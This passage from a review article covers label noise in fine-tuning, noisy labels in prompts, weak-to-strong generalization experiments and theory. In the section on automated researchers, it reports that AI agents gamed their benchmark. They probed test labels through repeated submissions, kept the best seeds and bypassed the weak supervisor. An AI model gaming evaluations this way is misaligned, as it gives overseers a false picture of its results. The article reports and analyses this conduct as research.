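When the errors were scattered, the repair removed nearly all of the gap between measured and true accuracy. When the crowd shared the same errors, the model had learned those mistakes from its training data and agreed with them in the test set. Its measured accuracy was therefore 7 points too high, and the repair hardly changed that. Chong and colleagues also advise against using a repaired test set to compare different kinds of models, since the repair may favour models that resemble the one used for cleaning. Having people check the flagged labels reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because they never see the errors the model missed.

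Other items have no single correct label. For IMDB and Amazon, Chong and colleagues had five crowd workers judge each flagged review, and counted a flag as correct unless at least three of them endorsed the original label. Of 1,310 IMDB reviews that Confident Learning had flagged, 769 kept their label, 183 got a different label from a majority, and 358 got no majority. Precision is 41% if the last group counts as errors, but 14% if only the reviews with an agreed correction count. Relabelling can't fix the 358 reviews without a majority, because it would only replace one debatable label with another that reflects the relabeller's opinion.

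## Whether larger models are more robust

Larger pretrained models usually have better features, which make the true pattern easier to find among wrong labels, but they also have more weights in which to store the errors. Size can help or hurt even without memorization, as the idealized averaging classifier shows. Suppose a small model gives each input 100 features with a signal strength of 1.5, and a large model gives it 1,000 features with a signal strength of 2. After training on 1,000 clean examples, the large model's classifier is more accurate, at 96.3% against 92.9%. With 40% random label noise, it is less accurate, at 77.1% against 84.9%. The wrong labels shrink the signal for both models, but the random part of the average is larger when there are more features. With some other values, the large model would remain more accurate as the noise increased.

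The answer also depends on what counts as robust. A larger model can score higher than a smaller one at every noise rate and still lose more points when noisy labels replace clean ones.

### Three models on three tasks

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B (about 500 million) and Llama-2-7B (7 billion). Each model learned to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative, to answer questions about a passage, and to translate English sentences into French. The first two tasks had 10,000 training examples each, and translation had 20,000. The researchers corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training targets by flipping the sentiment labels, swapping in answers to other questions, and replacing translations with unrelated French sentences.

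The table gives scores on 1,000 clean test examples per task: accuracy for sentiment, F1 for question answering, and BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) for translation.

| Task | Model | Clean | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment | Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
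| Question answering | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Question answering | Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Question answering | Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Translation | Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Translation | Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

As controls, the researchers left the targets correct and put typing or grammar errors into the same shares of the inputs. These errors changed scores by less than 3 points and sometimes improved them. The one exception is GPT-2's question-answering score, which rose from 34.9 with 30% typing errors to 44.0 with 40%. The 44.0 is well above the model's clean score and looks like a mistake.

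The researchers conclude that wrong labels hurt smaller models more in sentiment analysis and translation, but larger models more in question answering. The sentiment results only partly support this. With 40% of labels flipped, Llama-2 lost 9 points and GPT-2 lost 16, but Qwen2, four times the size of GPT-2, lost 37. In translation, GPT-2 lost nearly two thirds of its BLEU score, but that score was only 5 with clean data, so the model could hardly translate even without noise.

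Llama-2's scores also change in ways that label noise can't explain. Its question-answering score falls to 52.2 at 30% noise but recovers to 73.9 at 40%, and its sentiment accuracy is higher with 30% of the labels flipped than with none. The likely cause is chance differences between training runs. The researchers reran Llama-2 on sentiment with 40% of the labels flipped, using three more random seeds, which set the adapters' starting weights and the order of the data. The accuracies were 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, compared with about 94% on clean labels. GPT-2's 75.5% and Qwen2's 57.7% both fall within this range, and the study doesn't report repeated runs for either model, so its ranking of the three models at 40% noise is not reliable.

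### What else differed between the models

The researchers fully fine-tuned only GPT-2. They trained the two larger models with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each. To check whether this mattered, they also trained GPT-2 with LoRA on the sentiment task. With 40% of labels flipped, it reached 73.9%, against 75.5% with full fine-tuning, and they conclude that the training method doesn't explain the differences between models. That conclusion is reasonable for GPT-2 on sentiment. The result also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that LoRA's advantage on SST-5 appeared late in training, since these sentiment runs lasted only three epochs.

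Other training settings differed too. In question answering, Llama-2 was trained with ten times the learning rate of the other two models and with batches of 8 examples instead of 32. Both choices make training less stable, which may be why its scores fluctuate. In translation, GPT-2 trained for 30 epochs, Llama-2 for 10 and Qwen2 for 3, so GPT-2 had far more time to memorize the wrong sentences. In sentiment classification, the adapters had rank 8 in Qwen2 and rank 32 in Llama-2.

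The wrong labels may not have been random either. The appendix compares two ways of choosing which 40% of the reviews to mislabel for GPT-2. Choosing them at random gave 82.3%. Choosing them by influence, an estimate of how strongly each example affects the model, gave 75.5%, which is also the figure in the main results. If the reviews for the other models were also chosen by influence, each model may have had a different set of wrong labels.

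The study reports only final test scores, not peak accuracy or how many of the flipped training labels each model fitted. Its results therefore don't show whether a model failed to find the pattern or found it and then memorized the errors.

### What the noise changed inside the models

The researchers also compared each model trained on noisy data with its clean counterpart, layer by layer. They first compared attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Wrong labels changed attention more than typing or grammar errors did, but the changes were small and the order of the most attended tokens stayed nearly the same. The changes were mostly in the first layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2, and extended from the first layers to the middle layers of Llama-2.

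The hidden states changed much more. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, and it is 1 when the geometric patterns are identical up to rotation. Early layers stayed similar, but similarity fell in the later layers, from which a simple classifier could best predict the answer. Two clean models trained with different seeds had a CKA of at least 0.89, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 under noise, so differences between seeds can't account for the change. The hidden states changed even for inputs whose predicted label stayed the same. In Qwen2's last layer, with 40% of sentiment labels flipped, CKA was 0.61 for those inputs and 0.26 for inputs whose prediction had changed.

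The researchers infer that label noise acts mainly on the layers with the most information about the task. Dankers and Titov's layer swaps are a reason for caution, since early layers mattered most for memorized errors in their 12-layer models. The two findings are compatible because small changes in early layers can add up to a large difference in later ones, and CKA shows where the representations differ but not which weights caused the difference.

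### Larger models memorize faster

The evidence on how fast models memorize is clearer. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They counted a token as memorized if the model ranked it first given the preceding training text. On a corpus of 103 million tokens, larger models needed fewer passes through the data to memorize 90% of it. This also held when they compared models at the same learning rate. When the models filled in masked words instead of predicting the next one, small models memorized faster at first, and large ones overtook them once the memorized share passed 60% to 70%.

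Larger models had also memorized more of the text by the time their validation performance started to get worse, and they forgot less of it during later training. But this measure of memorization counts every correctly predicted token, including those that a good model would guess without having seen the text. The experiment shows that larger models fit their training data sooner, which would include any wrong labels. Because the text contained no deliberate errors, the experiment can't show whether fitting wrong labels does more harm to larger models.

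Liu and Lu trained two-layer networks with 17 to 4,097 hidden neurons on modular addition with label noise. Larger networks fitted the wrong answers sooner. Test accuracy got worse as the networks approached the size at which they could just fit every label, then improved as they grew further, a pattern called double descent. Beyond that size, bigger networks were at least as accurate on new sums, though they had memorized all the errors.

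So faster memorization and better generalization can go together. Liu and Lu also found limits to the benefit of size. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, moved the turning point to larger networks, and accuracy stopped improving with size for two of the activation functions they tried. A pretrained model of several billion parameters is probably well past the turning point on a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, since even its adapters have many more degrees of freedom than there are wrong labels. It is unclear whether its accuracy would then improve with size as it did in Liu and Lu's small networks, which learned a single exact rule from scratch over 200,000 epochs.

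### Wrong labels in the prompt

Language models can also learn a task from a few labelled examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. The weights don't change, so the model can't memorize a wrong label in the prompt the way it can during training. Its predictions depend on the balance between the examples and what it has already learned about words such as "positive" and "negative".

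Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models 16 examples per class and flipped an increasing share of the labels. They measured accuracy against the true labels, averaged over several two-class tasks. The accuracy of small models hardly changed. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, are the best test of size because they share their training data and procedure. Their accuracy fell as low as 31%. The accuracy of Flan-PaLM, the same models after further training on instructions, never fell below chance, so instruction training made them keep using the labels' usual meaning.

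If every label is flipped, the examples are as informative as correct ones, and a model that follows them has learned the mapping in the prompt. A score of 22.5% is therefore not necessarily a failure. Whether the model should follow the flipped labels depends on whether the person who wrote the prompt intended them.

Insensitivity to wrong labels can also be a sign of weakness. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) measured how much accuracy changes with the share of correct labels in the prompt. Over 17 classification datasets, each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points on average, so mislabelling a fifth of the examples would lower it by about 6 points. Sensitivity was very low mostly on tasks the model could barely do. It rose with size from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to GPT-J (6 billion), then stayed roughly level up to GPT-3 (175 billion),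 while accuracy with correct labels kept improving.

Newer open models show the same trend less regularly. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, put eight examples with systematically wrong labels in the prompt. Google's Gemma 3 models, of three sizes, lost these amounts compared with eight correct examples:

| Model | AG News (four topics) | SST-2 (two sentiments) |
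|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 77.7% to 68.4% | 84.2% to 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 85.0% to 66.2% | 90.7% to 81.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.7% to 46.9% | 93.1% to 63.0% |

The loss grew steadily with model size on AG News, but on SST-2 the mid-sized model lost the least. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't override the usual meaning of a label, because the "semantic override rate" was zero in every test. But that rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracies are more informative. Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction training, scored 37.4% on SST-2 with flipped examples. SST-2 has only two labels, so the model gave the flipped label in about 63% of cases. The instruction-trained version scored 47.4%, which fits the PaLM result.

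Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer an explanation based on a very simple transformer. It learns to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt, and the rank r of its attention matrix stands for its size. The best model of rank r uses only the r directions in which the inputs vary most, and multiplies direction i by

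N / ((N + 1)λᵢ + Σλ),

where N is the number of examples in each pretraining prompt, λᵢ is the variance of the inputs along direction i, and Σλ is the total variance. If N is large, the factor is about 1/λᵢ. Using direction i then adds an error of about σ²/M when a prompt has M examples and the noise in their labels has variance σ². Leaving it out costs about λᵢ, the signal it carries. (This ignores random variation in the inputs.) For a weak direction with λᵢ = 0.05 and noise with σ² = 1, 16 examples add an error of 0.063, so the small model that ignores the direction does better. With 64 examples the added error is 0.016, and the larger model wins.

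This explains why a larger model could suffer more from random errors in a short prompt, but not why large models follow labels that are all flipped, since those aren't random. The disadvantage can also change with training. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained small transformers of three sizes on similar problems, adding random noise to the labels during training. The added noise made the models more accurate on very noisy prompts. On clean prompts, the two larger sizes stayed about as accurate, while the smallest became notably worse.

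### An experiment that would settle it

Experiments with prompts can't establish whether larger models are more robust to label noise in fine-tuning, but the PaLM comparison shows that a good test needs models that differ only in size. The Pythia models would suit this test because they range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. Testing five sizes would be enough to show whether the effect of size is steady.

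Researchers should train each model size with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, using the same data and number of epochs. They should try the same number of learning rates for each size and choose among them on a small clean validation set, since predictable errors can make a noisy set misleading. The noise should include random flips, pair flips and real errors made by people or labelling rules, at 10%, 20% and 40%. Labels written by a weaker model would also be useful, since the size of the model being trained may matter differently with them.

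Several times per epoch, the researchers should record test accuracy and how often the model predicts the noisy label and the true label on mislabelled examples. If larger models are better at finding the pattern, their lead in peak accuracy should hold or widen as noise increases. If their capacity is the problem, they should start predicting the noisy labels sooner, and their accuracy should fall further from its peak. Both could happen at once, as in Liu and Lu's networks. In that case, a practitioner who can stop training at the right moment should choose the larger model, while one who has to train for a fixed time may do better with a smaller one.

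Five seeds per setting would require 450 noisy runs and 50 clean ones, before any tuning. Five may be too few at 40% noise. The four Llama-2 sentiment scores have a standard deviation of about 31 points, so an average of five runs would have a standard error of about 14 points. Reporting how many runs collapse and the accuracy of the rest would be more informative than a single average over all runs.

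## Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

Developers fine-tune chat models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers, which works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a future model writes a million lines of intricate code, its reviewers may be unable to check whether the code does what they asked, and their labels will contain errors. Nobody can test this directly yet, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used a small language model in place of the people and a much larger one in place of the future model.

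A large model trained on a small model's labels could learn to copy the small model, including its mistakes, because training rewards matching the labels. But the large model may already have learned how to do the task in pretraining. The labels then only have to indicate which task is wanted, and the large model can outperform the small one. This is called weak-to-strong generalization.

### Three models and one ratio

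The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on true labels.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples. For most tasks these weak labels are probabilities, such as 0.8 for "yes".
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels.

As a control, the researchers fine-tune a copy of the large model on true labels and call its score the ceiling. They test all three models against true labels and compute the performance gap recovered:

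PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the supervisor scores 70%, the student 82% and the ceiling model 90%, PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it is worse. The ratio is unreliable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 70% and a ceiling of 72%, a student that scores one point higher by chance raises PGR by 0.5.

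### Results on three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They turned 22 language datasets into yes/no questions on topics such as ethics, sentiment and commonsense reasoning. In the chess task, the model predicted the best next move in a puzzle. In the reward-modelling task, it predicted which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred, using data collected to train ChatGPT.

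| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR stays roughly level |

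Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of sizes. But PGR compares the student only with its supervisor and the ceiling, so it can miss cases where the weak labels made the large model worse. In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same large model without any fine-tuning. The poor result in reward modelling is also discouraging because that task is closest to how developers use human judgments today.

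### Three remedies, each for a different task

The most effective remedy on the language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss, which lets the student disagree with its supervisor. It replaces the weak label in the cross-entropy loss with the mixture

(1 − α) · w + α · s,

where w is the supervisor's probability for "yes" and s is the student's own current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the right answer is "yes", the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.3, and the student gives it 0.9. The student's prediction rounds to 1, so with α = 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and training now pushes the student toward "yes".

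The method raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Smaller students did slightly worse with it, probably because their own predictions were less reliable. It rounds exactly half of each batch to 1, which assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common. The method would need changes for unbalanced classes, and the balancing isn't practical when a task has many possible answers.

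For chess, Burns and colleagues used bootstrapping, in which the small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for a larger one still, and so on up to the student. Using two intermediate sizes raised PGR, most for the largest students. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

Generative fine-tuning improved reward modelling. Before seeing any weak labels, the student trained to predict the text of all the chatbot answers, without labels showing which ones people preferred. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. The answers could still have leaked some information, because people or stronger models may have written them.

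### Weak labels as label noise

A weak model's errors are instance-dependent noise, since they depend on what the model finds difficult. The reward models trained on each preference pair only once, in a single epoch. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose and then started to fall well before the end of that epoch. With only one pass over the data, the student was learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorizing individual wrong labels, much as a model can learn an annotator's habit of marking long reviews as negative.

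Stopping training at the best point according to the true labels raised PGR by about 0.05 in reward modelling. On the language tasks, it gave a PGR 0.15 higher than training to the end and 0.10 higher than stopping according to weak validation labels, so stopping by weak labels achieved only about a third of the possible gain.

Agreement between the two models is another measure of how much the student copies the supervisor's errors. A perfect student would agree with a 70% accurate supervisor on 70% of yes/no questions. If a student agrees with that supervisor on 80%, the two must share errors on at least 10% of the questions, or a third of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues consistently found agreement above the supervisor's accuracy, often by a noticeable margin. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong.

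Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even without early stopping and despite having more capacity to fit those errors. Size was therefore an advantage, at least when fine-tuning data was limited and the students had never learned to predict the outputs of small models.

Several standard defences against label noise brought no improvement, including LoRA at every rank tested, generalized cross-entropy, stronger weight decay, dropout, and training a linear probe before the whole model. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. The researchers didn't fully tune these methods, but the failures fit the earlier evidence that LoRA and robust losses help most against random errors.

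### Equal error rates, different errors

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of label errors matters. They trained linear probes on a language model's features for SciQ, a set of science questions. Each weak supervisor could use only the first k features, while the student could use all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The students barely improved on their supervisors. The researchers then trained students on true labels, with enough flipped at random to match the weak labels' error rate. These students became much more accurate than their labels.

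A third version randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

They also fine-tuned whole models on several language datasets, using labels from an actual weak model and five synthetic sets with the same error rate. The synthetic sets had wrong labels on:

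- randomly chosen examples,
- the longest prompts,
- the shortest prompts,
- the examples about which the ceiling model was least confident,
- the examples that the ceiling model got right with the most confidence.

PGR varied widely across the label sets. With random errors, the student often improved throughout training, learning the task and ignoring the wrong labels. With a weak model's errors, it often outperformed its supervisor at first, then learned the supervisor's mistakes. With errors on the longest prompts, it learned the errors much faster because length is a simple rule.

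In the most extreme test, each prompt included a sentence giving the weak label as someone's opinion about whether the answer was correct, which made the label trivial to copy. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

### Why the results may be too optimistic

That last test is relevant to a limitation that Burns and colleagues acknowledge. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they learn from so much human writing. They could therefore easily reproduce human errors, whereas today's large models have had little training in imitating small ones. The finding that larger students copy fewer errors may not hold when the supervisors are people.

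Their other reservation is that the students may have seen the benchmark tasks during pretraining, for example as science questions on a forum. Human text contains human-level answers to such questions, but there may be no text that demonstrates superhuman abilities. To test whether a student needs such examples, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label ImageNet photographs. They then trained a linear probe on these labels, using features from DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2 that also learned from unlabeled images. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. The student thus surpassed its supervisor without having seen class labels in pretraining, though DINO had learned from the same kind of images as those in the test.

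Pretraining seems to be necessary for the effect in language models. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the reward-modelling experiment with 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. A model of about 1 billion parameters from the same family supplied the labels, and the student was a linear classifier on each checkpoint's frozen features. At roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, the student failed to beat its supervisor. The student's accuracy then rose with further pretraining and eventually levelled off.

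Yao and colleagues also found that the accuracy of linear probes on Pythia's features closely tracked the weak-to-strong results, with an R² of about 0.90 on a dataset about harmless answers. This strong correlation is unsurprising because their student was itself a linear classifier on those features. Testing whether probe accuracy also predicts the results of full fine-tuning would be more informative.

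### Replications with open models and unfamiliar data

EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, repeated the language experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B, both fine-tuned with LoRA. Every model was almost perfect on four of the 25 datasets, and PGR was positive on the other 21. The basic effect therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's private models.

The remedies did less well. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the two losses were equally likely to win on each dataset, the confidence loss would win on 16 or more about 1.3% of the time. However, tests that account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which suggests that many of its wins were small and that it sometimes lost by a lot. EleutherAI points out that the confidence loss had little effect at comparable model sizes in the original study.

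EleutherAI also tried having the student relabel its own training data, dropping the 10% of labels that disagreed most with a probe or nearest-neighbour vote, replacing the weak labels with the probe's or vote's predictions, and training only on examples where the student's predictions were uncertain. None of these methods helped consistently. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model has learned about these tasks. But the ceiling model, which was trained on true labels, still did better in many cases, so this explanation holds only if it learned something new from those labels.

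A supervisor can also face inputs unlike those it trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak model on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had it label corrupted ones. For 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the student trained on those labels did worse than its supervisor, so PGR was negative. The original experiments did not have this problem because the supervisor's and the student's training data came from the same source.

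Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, trains several weak supervisors from different random starting points and uses a weighted average of their predictions as the student's target. Training adjusts the weights together with the student's classifier, so the weight could shift to whichever supervisor the student resembles at the start. To reduce this risk, RAVEN begins with only the examples on which all the supervisors agree and keeps the weights equal during that phase. Jeon and colleagues report gains of more than 30% over the best alternatives on unfamiliar data, and say that the most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the largest weight. But no weighting can correct an error that all the supervisors make, and supervisors trained on the same data probably share many errors.

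### AI agents that search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could write code, train models and share findings. They tried to raise PGR for Qwen3-4B-Base, which was trained on labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to predict which of two chat answers is better. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

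Many of the methods they found would be familiar from research on label noise. One, which scored 0.78, estimates how often the weak model errs on each kind of example and combines this with the strong model's own opinion by Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model, before any training, gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, but the weak label says B. If the weak model is right 70% of the time on such examples, the probability of A becomes

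(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

If the weak model is only guessing, the probability stays at 0.8. The student trains on these probabilities, and its predictions are then used to re-estimate the error rates.

The 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method would do on new data. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which turned the test set into a validation set. They tried many random seeds and kept the best. They also changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the true labels of the test examples they were least sure of. On the maths and coding tasks, some agents ignored the weak supervisor. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, and others ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the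 researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

Testing the finished methods on other tasks gives better evidence, though the researchers still allowed the methods' settings to be retuned for those tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, where the best human-tuned method scored about half as much. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relies on the strong model's predictions before fine-tuning, which were much weaker for code.

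When Wen and colleagues tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a large commercial model, it did not transfer. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as the Bayes' rule method that had scored 0.78. The strong model's untrained preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that reading those preferences from a single token was too crude, and that letting the model reason first might work better.

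## Why a student can outperform the model that labelled its data

When a student becomes more accurate than its supervisor, as in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, something must have kept it from learning the supervisor's mistakes. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and most of the proofs concern regression with linear models or small networks, where a model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth.

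### Errors that the student cannot express

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a student that keeps its pretrained features and trains only a function on top of them. They assume that the set of functions the student can choose from is convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. Linear functions meet this condition. They also assume that one function in the set matches the truth exactly. If the student picks the function closest to the weak labels, then

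student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels. With a supervisor error of 0.30 and a misfit of 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

The proof treats each function as a point, with similar functions close together. The truth lies inside the convex set, the supervisor usually lies outside it, and the student is the point in the set nearest to the supervisor. In the triangle between these three points, the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from the student toward the truth would reach a point in the set closer to the supervisor, so the student wouldn't be the nearest point. The squared length of the longest side (the supervisor's error) is therefore at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides (the student's error and the misfit).

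Suppose two questions mean the same thing and the true score for both is 1. The supervisor gives them 1.6 and 0.8, so its mean squared error is (0.36 + 0.04)/2 = 0.20. The student's features are identical for both questions, so it has to give them the same score, and 1.2 fits the labels best. The student's mean squared error is 0.04 against the true scores and 0.16 against the supervisor's labels. The student has removed the supervisor's inconsistency but kept its tendency to score too high.

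A student with poor features also has a large misfit, so a large misfit is a good sign only if the features suit the task. The bound has an extra term when no available function matches the truth exactly, and a finite training set adds more. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's gain over the labelling model matched the misfit almost exactly.

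*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the bound to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, so it also covers classification. When the set of student models isn't convex, the paper bounds the error of a weighted average of k strong models, with an extra error term that shrinks to zero as k grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) points out that the set is convex when only the last linear layer is trained. The bound therefore applies to linear probes but doesn't directly cover LoRA or full fine-tuning.

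### Correct labels on points with two patterns

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, look for the cause in the data. Some inputs contain an easy pattern that both models can use, some contain a hard pattern that only the student can use, and some contain both. The supervisor labels the last group well because it can use the easy pattern. The student learns the hard pattern from those labels and can then apply it to inputs that contain only the hard pattern.

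Suppose a supervisor gives 1,000 inputs yes/no labels. Some inputs have an easy pattern, and the supervisor labels 95% of these correctly. The others have a harder pattern, and it guesses their labels. The student learns both patterns and is right 95% of the time on each.

| Pattern in the input | Inputs | Supervisor right | Student right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 600 | 570 | 570 |
| Both | 200 | 190 | 190 |
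| Hard only | 200 | 100 | 190 |
| All | 1,000 | 860 | 950 |

The student can learn the hard pattern only if there are enough overlapping inputs. Here they supply 190 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, a surplus of 180 correct labels. Guessing on the 200 hard-only inputs typically produces a surplus of about 14 in either direction, which is too small to matter. With only 20 overlapping and 380 hard-only inputs, the overlapping inputs supply a surplus of 18 while guessing typically produces one of about 19 in either direction, so the student learns little.

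The supervisor's errors on hard-only inputs also have to be scattered. If it labelled all of those inputs "no", the student could learn to do the same, just as a model can learn an annotator's habits.

Datasets don't mark which inputs overlap, so Shin and colleagues estimate which ones do. They treat inputs on which the supervisor has low confidence as hard-only. Among the rest, they count as overlapping those whose features have the largest inner product with a hard-only input. They report that when they fine-tuned pretrained models, weak-to-strong gains tracked the estimated share of overlapping inputs. They also use this share to choose which data source to sample from, and they recommend prioritizing data with more overlap over new training algorithms.

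### Stopping before the student learns the errors

A student can outperform its supervisor if training stops early, even when it could reproduce all of the supervisor's errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) showed this for two-layer networks whose first layer has fixed random weights. The student is just a wider network than the supervisor, and neither is pretrained.

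Suppose errors are scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1, and the supervisor's error is 0.10. If the supervisor is the best least-squares fit to the true function that its width allows, its predictions are 0.9 times the true function plus an unrelated component with a mean square of 0.09. The missing tenth of the true function adds an error of 0.1² = 0.01, and the unrelated component adds the other 0.09.

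The student learns different components at different speeds. By time t it has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of a component with speed ψ. If the speed is 1 for the true function and 0.01 for the unrelated component, the student's error changes as follows:

| Training time | Multiple of the true function learned | Share of the unrelated component learned | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.186 |
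| 5 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.100 |

The student's error can't fall below 0.01, the square of the supervisor's error, because the labels don't contain the missing tenth of the true function. Medvedev and colleagues proved that the square is the limit in their setting and that linear networks can reach it. For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, they found an exponent of about 1.49 under an additional assumption. Ignoring constants, a supervisor error of 0.01 would give a student error of about 0.001 instead of 0.0001.

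Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, showed that a ReLU student's error can fall to about the square of its supervisor's error when the true function has a single level of complexity. Their proof assumes that the random features can be replaced with Gaussian ones, which agrees with their simulations. The gain shrinks when the true function mixes simple and complex parts. If the supervisor is too narrow to learn one part, the student can improve on the supervisor's error by at most a constant factor, no matter when its training stops. Even if the supervisor can learn every part, a faint complex part may take the student so long to learn that it picks up errors before learning it. In their example, the exponent drops from 2 to 5/3, so a supervisor error of 0.001 gives a student error of about 0.00001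 instead of 0.000001.

Penalizing large weights can have a similar effect to early stopping. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* shows that, with such a penalty, training on weak labels can improve the rate at which test error falls.

Limiting the number of weak labels can also be enough for a student to outperform its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a linear supervisor and student that have the same features and train to convergence without a regularization penalty. The student outperforms its supervisor if the number of weak labels is in an intermediate range. With too few labels it misses much of the signal, and with too many it reproduces the supervisor's noise.

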